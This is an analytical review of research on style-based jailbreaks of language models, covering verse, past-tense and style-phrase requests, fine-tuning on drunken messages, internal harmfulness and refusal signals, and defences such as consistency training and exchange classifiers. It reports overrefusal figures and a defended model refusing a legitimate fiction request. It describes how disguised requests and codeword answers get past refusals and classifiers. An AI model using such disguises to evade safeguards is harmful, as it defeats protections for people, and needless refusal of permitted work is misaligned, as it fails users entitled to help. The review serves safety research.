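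The 98.5% figure may make the model's response to verse look more sophisticated than it is. Attention to punctuation was the strongest clue that a prompt was prose. The poems were also more than three times as long as the prose on average. Each head distributes a fixed total of attention, so a typical token in a longer prompt gets less. The probe could have been detecting length and layout as much as literary features. Comparing poems and prose of equal length and similar punctuation would be a stricter test.

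The weak safety results also support only limited conclusions. The researchers suggest that the signal that determines whether the model refuses or complies may lie in parts of the model that process information after attention has gathered it. Averaging could also have hidden a few important attention heads. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how far attention explains a model's output, partly because very different attention patterns can lead to the same prediction. All of these results come from one model with its reasoning mode switched off, so they may not apply to a larger model that reasons before it answers.

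### Styles that models associate with helping

Many harmful requests in standard safety tests already contain a stylistic phrase. For example, if cake recipes were forbidden, "Create a list of sponge-cake recipes" would combine the phrase "create a list of" with the forbidden subject. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when such phrases are missing.

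The researchers used GPT-4o to reduce 2,134 harmful queries from seven public tests to their core content, using only words from the original. Another model checked that the meaning had survived, and the researchers inspected 100 examples themselves. They then gave both versions of every query to 36 models. Removing the extra wording lowered the success rate in 32 of them. The effect was largest in Mistral's models and smallest in the Gemma and Llama families, where the success rate rose in some models.

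Removing a style phrase can also make a request vaguer, which may explain some of the difference. "Create a list of sponge-cake recipes" asks for recipes, but "Sponge-cake recipes" only names a topic, and a model might respond with a remark about the history of sponge cake. In a smaller experiment, Xiao and colleagues attached six fixed style phrases to 50 hand-picked harmful goals. All six raised the success rate, but the experiment again compared them with a bare statement of the goal. Adding a plain phrase such as "Tell me about" to each goal would have been a better control.

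#### Attention to the style phrase

Xiao and colleagues also measured how much attention each model, except GPT-4o mini, gave to the style phrase compared with the harmful content. Among these 35 models, those that gave relatively more attention to the phrase tended to show a larger effect. The rank correlation was 0.456, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the models rank in the same order on both measures.

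The correlation is moderate, and the 35 models are not fully independent. Models from the same developer often share training data and design, and Mistral's models tended to score high on both measures. A few differences between developers could therefore account for much of the pattern. The correlation also disappeared on two of the seven tests. Even a stronger correlation wouldn't show that attention to the phrase caused the models to comply.

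Training data provides more direct evidence about learned compliance. In the published data used to teach the OLMo models to follow instructions, Xiao and colleagues found that phrases that made a jailbreak succeed were more common than phrases that didn't. This would be expected if models learn to associate familiar phrases with helping, though common phrases may also be clearer instructions.

#### Fine-tuning on lists and poems

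To test for a causal effect, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. They made several versions of this training set. Every request asked for a list in one version and for a poem in another. Other versions kept the original mixture of styles or removed the style phrases. The researchers then tested each fine-tuned model on the 2,134 harmful queries in each style.

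Every version made the model less safe, as earlier studies of fine-tuning on harmless data had found. But the success rate rose most when the harmful queries matched the style of the training data. Replacing some of the styled examples with plain ones made the rise smaller, while moving the style phrase from the beginning of a request to the end made little difference. The original mixture of styles reduced safety the least overall. Because all the versions covered the same subjects, the result is good evidence that a model can learn compliance from style.

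In a larger set of runs, the researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless requests in each of six styles. The table shows by how many percentage points the success rate for harmful queries in the matching style changed.

| Style of the training requests | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
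| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Computer code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

Matching styles can't explain all of these increases. Fine-tuning on Dolly, an ordinary set of about 15,000 varied instructions, raised the success rate of the original harmful queries by 30 to 42 points. The smaller experiment, which tested every trained style against every other, is therefore better evidence for the role of style. Xiao and colleagues also found that 50 refusal examples in the matching style prevented the increases, and based their defence, SafeStyle, on this result. Either a coverage gap or learned compliance would explain why these examples work.

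#### Asking for a poem and writing one

The poem condition in these experiments differs from the verse jailbreak. Xiao and colleagues wrote requests in prose that asked for an answer in verse, such as "Write a poem about baking a sponge cake", while Bisconti and colleagues wrote the request itself as a poem. Chatbot users often ask for poems, so a model has many examples from which to learn that such requests are harmless. Few users write their requests in verse, so a model probably sees too few examples to learn the same about them.

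Learned compliance therefore explains the effect of familiar phrases such as "create a list of" better than it explains the effect of verse. A coverage gap or softened vocabulary is a better explanation for verse. Xiao and colleagues' experiment with 50 goals also suggests that a phrase doesn't have to be familiar to weaken refusal. The phrase with the strongest effect asked for an answer in Shakespearean English, which is unlikely to be common in training data.

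### Models trained on drunken writing

Fine-tuning on an unusual style can weaken refusal even when the training texts contain no harmful requests. In *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) fine-tuned models on messages people wrote while drunk.

The researchers collected about 63,600 messages from Reddit and a website for drunken texts, and trained language models on about 57,200 of them. They then tested the models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The jailbreak success rate was 41% on GPT-4, 51% on Llama 2 7B, 63% on Llama 3.1 8B and 74% on Mistral 7B. In a separate privacy test, GPT-4 also became much more likely to answer that revealing someone's secret was acceptable.

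Shetty and colleagues suggest that the models learned something like drunk people's lowered inhibitions along with their language. To test whether misspellings alone would weaken refusal, they fine-tuned other copies on ordinary conversations with added typing errors.

| Model | Drunken messages | Ordinary conversations with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 50% |
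| Mistral 7B | 74% | 85% |

The figures don't firmly support Shetty and colleagues' claim that this comparison rules out surface style as the sole cause. Typos alone produced about four-fifths of the drunken rate on the two Llama models and exceeded it on Mistral. With 100 requests per test, none of the three differences is statistically significant if the results are treated as independent samples.

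The evidence better supports the conclusion that fine-tuning on casual text without refusals can weaken earlier safety training. Training a copy on the same conversations without typos would show whether the typos mattered. The abuse in some of the drunken messages doesn't seem to be the cause, because removing the toxic messages raised the success rate on two of the three models and lowered it by only three points on the third.

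The scoring was also lenient. The judge could count an answer as a success if it seemed compliant and contained some related information, even if that information was of little use. Some of the drunken answers were barely coherent.

Unlike a style-based jailbreak, this method changes the model. An attacker would need permission to fine-tune it, and OpenAI's safety checks blocked the researchers from fine-tuning GPT-3.5. The study is therefore better evidence of how fragile refusal training is than of how a model responds to a drunk user's request.

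### Whether a model recognizes harm that it doesn't refuse

A style-based jailbreak could work either because the model fails to recognize the request as harmful or because it recognizes the harm and still doesn't refuse. OpenAI's o1 models seemed to recognize the harm in some past-tense requests and answer anyway. Since 2025, several groups have looked for this distinction inside models.

As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers, called a direction, that corresponds to a concept such as harmfulness. A common method is to subtract one average from another:

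direction = average activations for harmful prompts − average activations for harmless prompts

They can then measure how strongly a new prompt activates that direction. They can also add the direction to the model's activations, which is called steering, and see how its behaviour changes.

Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply should begin. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that harmful requests had similar activations at the last token of the message, whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last formatting token, the requests that the model would refuse had similar activations, including harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the last message token and a refusal direction from the last formatting token.

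To show that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, researchers gave models a harmless request followed by a question about whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

This shows that the directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that steering towards refusal leaves a model's judgement unchanged. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction may simply have made that word more likely. A reader of the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, raised a related objection. The researchers replied that the direction may produce the words of a refusal more directly than it produces a decision to decline.

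#### Evidence from other jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally weakened the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal strong. Their detector, based on the harmfulness signal, caught 75% of the successful persuasion prompts on Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, caught 17.8%. Qwen2's activations evidently contained information about the harm that its answers didn't reflect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that jailbreaks reduce activity along the refusal direction.

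In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five model families. They then examined three kinds of successful jailbreaks, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a persona | Strong | Weak |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | Weak | Strong |
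| CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code | Weak | Weak |

In the PAIR result, the model complied even though the refusal signal was strong, so a refusal signal in the prompt doesn't guarantee a refusal.

Chua and colleagues also measured both signals while the models were answering. With DAN and PAIR, both became strong once the harmful answer had begun. The researchers interpret this as the model recognizing what it is writing, but too late to stop. However, they derived the harmfulness direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so any harmful answer should score highly on it, whether or not the model recognizes what it is writing.

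#### Evidence from stylized requests

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Chua and colleagues examined verse or changes of tense. Zhao and colleagues studied jailbreaks that used optimized strings of characters, persuasion and prompt templates. Of the three jailbreaks Chua and colleagues studied, PAIR is the closest to a change of style because it produces ordinary prose, but its rewrites can also add a pretext or a new scene.

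*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that a jailbreak type called "poems" was among those that weakened the harmfulness signal most. But it was not among the most successful, and a persona jailbreak that weakened the signal less succeeded 96.88% of the time on one Qwen model. The label also might not refer to requests in verse, since Wei and colleagues' method of the same name put the harmful request in prose.

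The most direct evidence from inside a model about a change of style comes from Park and colleagues, who looked for the parts of a model that make past-tense requests succeed. They compared requests that the model refused only in the present tense with requests that it refused in both tenses. They estimated how much each connection inside the model affected its output, and identified attention heads that mattered only when the past tense had worked.

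Some of these heads responded to tense. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could tell past from present with 76.6% accuracy using the activity of a single head. Switching off the identified heads lowered the success rate of past-tense requests by 4 to 13 percentage points across the four models, while switching off random heads lowered it by only one or two. The identified heads seem to contribute to the jailbreak, but they explain only part of it, since even on Llama, where the effect was largest, the success rate fell only from 42% to 29%.

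The search may also have picked up some attention heads because of differences in the model's answers rather than the tense of the requests. The text the researchers analysed included the model's harmful answer for requests that worked only in the past tense, and a refusal for requests that the model always refused.

Park and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes the harm in a past-tense request, but that the tense prevents the refusal. This would fit the summaries of o1's reasoning. However, they based their conclusion partly on Zhao and colleagues' work and did not measure the harmfulness signal in their own prompts. Measuring both the harmfulness and refusal signals on matched present-tense and past-tense requests would test the conclusion directly. Measuring the same signals on poems, with and without their explicit vocabulary, could show whether softer words hide the harm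 from the model or only weaken its refusal.

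## Defences and what they cost

If a model fails to refuse a harmful request because its training examples lack that style, a developer can add examples of refusing requests written in it. But users can invent new styles faster than developers can list them, and a model trained on too many refusals starts refusing harmless requests. Other defences train the model to respond the same way to every wording of a request, rewrite the request before the model reads it, or check the answer before the user sees it.

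### Refusals in the missing style

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the simplest remedy by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests in the past tense. They reworded half of their 100 harmful requests in the past tense, paired each of the 394 resulting questions with a one-line refusal, and mixed these with ordinary conversations. After fine-tuning the model on this mixture, they attacked it with past-tense versions of the other 50 requests, again allowing 20 attempts each. They also measured how many of 100 borderline but harmless requests it refused.

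| Share of refusals in the mixture | Past-tense requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mixture contained the same 394 refusals. The researchers changed the share of refusals by varying the number of ordinary conversations, from about 19,300 in the 2% mixture to about 900 in the 30% mixture. The rise in overrefusal therefore came from having fewer examples of ordinary help, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off. Even the 2% mixture compares well with Llama-3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 27% of the past-tense requests.

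The researchers matched the harmless requests to the harmful ones in topic but not in tense. A model might therefore do well on this test even if it had learned to refuse questions about the past, including a historian's harmless ones. Adding harmless past-tense questions with helpful answers to the training data should reduce that risk, and testing the model on a separate set of such questions could show whether it had.

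Xiao and colleagues designed SafeStyle for developers who fine-tune a model on a particular style. It adds only 50 refusals to 10,000 harmless training examples and puts the refused requests in the same style as the rest. For real datasets that mix many styles, GPT-4o picks out common style phrases and works some of them into the 50 refusal examples.

The table shows how much fine-tuning three models on requests for poems changed the success rate of harmful requests for poems, in percentage points.

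| Model | No refusals added | Ordinary refusals | Poem-style refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |

Ordinary refusals prevented only part of the rise, while poem-style refusals prevented all of it. The models still learned to write better poems, though Gemma improved a little less than it did without refusals. In a separate test with lists, adding more than 50 refusals lowered the success rate further but made the answers worse. Xiao and colleagues measured quality on ordinary requests, so their results don't show whether the models became more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

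#### Whether one style protects another

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on requests for legal documents and tested it on harmful requests in six styles. Without added refusals, the average success rate rose by 56.3 points. With ordinary refusals it fell by 0.9 points, and with legal-style refusals by 1.5.

They take this as evidence that SafeStyle protects a model even against styles it hasn't seen. But matching the style improved the average by only 0.6 points, so nearly all of the protection came from including refusals in the mixture at all. The average also seems to include the legal style itself, and it hides how weak the protection was for that style. In the main experiment, ordinary refusals still left the success rate for harmful legal-style requests 9.6 points higher than before fine-tuning.

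Protection carries over between some styles, but a developer can't assume that it will work against the next style an attacker tries. Klerings and colleagues found that refusals phrased as commands gave almost no protection against conditionals. The SafeStyle tests used prose requests that asked for poems, so they don't show whether the method would stop a harmful request written in verse.

### Training for the same response in any wording

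Consistency training tries to make a model's response independent of the disguise. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. The output-based version has three steps:

1. Find a harmful request that the model refuses when it is plain but answers when it is disguised.
2. Record the model's own reply to the plain request.
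3. Train the model to give that reply to the disguised request.

In consistency training, the model generates its own training examples, so nobody has to write new refusals when the developer changes its rules or releases a better model. But the method depends on the model already behaving well. If it gives out the cake recipe when asked plainly, the training will teach it to do so however the request is styled.

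The activation-based version works on the numbers inside the model. It compares the activations for the disguised request with those that the original model produced for the plain one, and trains the model to reduce the difference:

loss = average of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model being trained and h₀ for those of the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Training on other token positions made the model behave erratically.

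Irpan and colleagues disguised their training requests by using role-play, adding text before or after them, or hiding them in long lists of harmless ones. They then tested the models on two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | ClearHarm jailbreaks that succeeded | WildguardTest jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
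|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output-based | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation-based | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

The output-based version stopped most of the jailbreaks but made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The activation-based version caused fewer of these refusals but gave much less protection. Output-based training had a better trade-off on Gemma 3 27B, where it lowered the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% and the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests answered from 97.1% to 89.4%.

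Some of the overrefusal on Gemini is probably avoidable. Developers normally include suspicious-looking requests that deserve an answer in a model's training, but Irpan and colleagues didn't. They also had other settings to choose from, some of which reduced helpfulness less but improved safety less.

#### Learning from the model's own attempts

Output-based training uses a fixed set of replies, which a model may memorize without learning to ignore disguises in general. In May 2026, Han and colleagues proposed an on-policy version, in which the model learns from replies it writes during training.

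They start with two copies of the same model and freeze one of them. The other copy receives the disguised request and writes a reply. The frozen copy receives the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply. Training then reduces the gap between the two probabilities:

gap at token t = log p(token t | disguised request) − log p₀(token t | plain request)

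In this formula, p is the probability from the copy being trained and p₀ is the probability from the frozen copy. Suppose the disguised cake request leads the copy being trained to begin "Cream the butter". The frozen copy is given only the plain request, which it would refuse, so it gives those words a very low probability. The large gap pushes the copy being trained towards a refusal.

Han and colleagues tested the result by training a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attacker had up to 40 attempts per request and could revise its prompt after each reply. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded, along with each defended model's scores in science, mathematics and instruction following.

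| Model | Consistency training | Attacks that succeeded | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | Output-based | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | On-policy | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | Output-based | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | On-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
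| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | Output-based | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | On-policy | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

On-policy training stopped nearly every attack, including those by an attacker that had practised on the defended model. However, Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points in both science and mathematics, and all three models became worse at following instructions, so the phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title understates the losses.

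The 0% for output-based training on gpt-oss-20b means little, because a model that rarely gives usable answers will also rarely give harmful ones. The model scored 3.5% on the science test, which is multiple choice with four options. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer at all.

The comparison may also be unfair to output-based training. Han and colleagues trained on the same 100 requests five to nine times, depending on the model, while Irpan and colleagues trained once on each of 830 to 1,330 examples. Heavy repetition encourages memorization, which may have caused part of the damage.

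#### Whether it would work on verse

Neither team reported results for verse or changes of tense. Han and colleagues trained and tested on role-play and invented scenarios, and gave their attacker examples of the same kind. Nothing prevented the attacker from writing a poem, but those examples made it unlikely to try.

Output-based and on-policy training could in principle use any matched pair, such as the sponge-cake command and its verse version. Both versions would have to ask for the same thing, because if the poem asked only why sponges rise, training the model to refuse it would teach overrefusal.

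Activation-based training would be harder to adapt, because a poem and a plain command rarely end in the same words. The only tokens they share might be the formatting that follows every message. Training on those tokens might still help, since Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal there, but Irpan and colleagues designed the method for disguises that leave the original request intact.

### Rewriting the request first

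A developer can also remove the style from the request without changing the model. Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite each emotional request in a neutral tone while keeping its meaning, and passed only the neutral version to the model under test. The table compares the average success rates for the 16 models they tested.

| Dataset | Direct request | Emotional rewrite | After tone removal |
|---|---|---|---|
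| MultiJail | 5% | 29% | 8% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 49% | 6% |
| HarmBench | 10% | 36% | 11% |

Removing the emotional style from the requests lowered the jailbreak success rate on HarmBench from 63% to 14% for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the most vulnerable models. Panda and Rai conclude from this drop that the style had caused much of the original rise.

In two of the datasets, the rates returned almost to their starting point, which fits that conclusion. But in JailbreakHub the rate fell to 6%, when it should have returned to about 32% if GPT-4.1 had removed only the tone. The rewriting may have softened the requests or dropped part of them. Attempts may also have been counted differently in the three columns, as the earlier results for individual tones suggest.

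The test was also easy, because GPT-4.1 was removing the tone from emotional versions it had written itself, and its instructions listed all eleven tones that might appear. Panda and Rai acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence. Such an attacker could choose another style or try to mislead the rewriting model.

Verse would be harder, because the rewriting model would have to decide what a poem is asking for. If it understood the poem about butter and a cold bowl, it would write something like "How do you bake a sponge cake?" and put the explicit words back. Sorokoletova and colleagues found that restoring such words changed whether a model gave a safe answer, so the method might work well when the interpretation is right.

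#### What happens to a harmless poem

Panda and Rai tested tone removal only on harmful requests, so its effect on ordinary users is unknown. If a user asks for a mournful poem about a cake that failed to rise, a careless rewrite might delete "mournful" as part of the user's tone, even though the word describes the poem.

If a user pasted in a poem and asked for comments on its rhythm, the rewriting model would remove that rhythm by turning the poem into neutral prose. Tone can also affect what a good answer would be. A frightened question about a medicine may come from someone who has just taken too much of it, but the neutral version could read like idle curiosity.

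A developer could avoid most of this by using the neutral version only to decide whether to refuse. If the request passed, the model would answer the original. Every message would still need an extra call to a language model, and a mistaken interpretation could block a harmless poem.

### Checking the answer

A harmful request can be written as a plain command, a poem or a story, but a useful answer to any of them has to contain the harmful instructions. A classifier that reads the answer should therefore be less affected by the request's style than one that reads only the request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion similarly suggest that rejecting harmful answers is easier than anticipating every wording that might produce them.

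The answer can also be disguised. If the user and the model agree to call flour "snow" and the oven "summer", a classifier that sees only the answer may classify it as harmless text about the weather. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which used one classifier for the request and another for the answer alone. Attackers got past the answer classifier by having the model write in metaphors and riddles or give chemicals harmless names.

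Anthropic's replacement is an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request, so it can detect that "snow" means flour. It runs while the model is still writing and can stop an answer partway through.

Disguising the answer also hurts the attacker by making the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, both of which scattered the request through a longer text and disguised the answer. The model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two is a concern for defenders because a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

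#### How well the classifiers held up

Cunningham and colleagues had human testers look for a single jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries |
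|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate halved when the classifier could read both sides of the conversation, but the counts are small. If this exchange classifier were only as strong as the older system, a difference at least this favourable to it would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also took longer to jailbreak. Four jailbreaks got at least half the detail on all eight questions from the older system, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

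The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it that uses less compute. The smaller classifier can flag conversations more readily, because a flagged conversation only goes to the larger one for a second check. This arrangement and more efficient software reduced the compute required by a factor of 5.4.

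In the final system, a probe does the first check. It reads the activations that the model produces anyway, so it adds almost no computation. For each token it calculates

score = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations and the training process sets the weights w and the constant b. During training, the researchers averaged these scores over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one misleading word would not mark a whole conversation as harmful. That matters for a phrase like "cake of soap".

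According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%, while Cunningham and colleagues put it at 23% for the system Anthropic first published in 2025.

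In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. That system flagged 0.05% of real conversations, while the 2025 system refused 0.38%. Some of the flagged conversations may have been harmful, so the false positive rate may be lower than the 0.05% that United Nations University reports.

The testers could use metaphor and riddles, but the published results don't separate literary jailbreaks from the rest. The classifiers also covered only weapons that could kill large numbers of people. They may help explain why Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no unsafe answers to disguised weapons requests in the humanities benchmark, but they wouldn't block a request for help with fraud or harassment written as a poem. A classifier for those subjects would probably flag far more harmless conversations, because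 fraud and cruelty are common subjects of fiction and news.

### Novelists, poets and scholars

The defences treat a request's style as a disguise, which works when it is one but not when the user really wants fiction. In an example from Han and colleagues, the user asks for a film scene in which a swindler contacts a victim and tries to trick them. Qwen3-8B wrote the scene after output-based training and refused after on-policy training. The paper presents the refusal as the better result.

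A crime writer could ask for a swindler's dialogue in good faith. This case is difficult because convincing dialogue could also be used in a real swindle. Many other scenes don't have this problem. A novel set in a bakery needs the heat and the smell of butter, but not the oven temperature. If the recipe were dangerous, a model trained to treat every bakery scene as a request for it would refuse to write scenes that don't need the recipe.

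The WildJailbreak result comes closest to measuring this drawback, because its harmless requests resemble jailbreaks in style. After output-based training, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73.1% of them, down from 98.1%. The set has only 105 requests, so the true figure after training could be between about 64% and 82%. Irpan and colleagues note that such requests are not typical of what users ask. Novelists may make them more often, but none of these studies tested literary work separately.

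A model can respond safely to a request for a dark story without refusing. Irpan and colleagues noticed that Gemini sometimes stayed in character while leaving out the harmful information, and did so more often after activation-based training. A novelist could use such a scene. However, they recorded whether a model refused but not the quality of its answers, so their tests don't show how good these scenes were.

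A developer who screens for verse itself risks flagging poets' harmless requests. Suppose one poem in 1,000 hides a harmful request, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful poems but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would then flag about 55 harmless poems for every harmful one. The filter would look accurate in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless poems, but it would still be a nuisance to poets in use.

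A classifier can have a low overall flag rate and still block most of the harmless questions scholars ask in a small field. If one conversation in 10,000 were about the history of chemical weapons and a classifier blocked all such conversations, its overall flag rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. Historians of the subject would find the model useless, but a developer could not tell this from a flag rate of 0.05% across all users. To detect the problem, the developer would have to test the classifier on harmless questions from that field and report the result separately.
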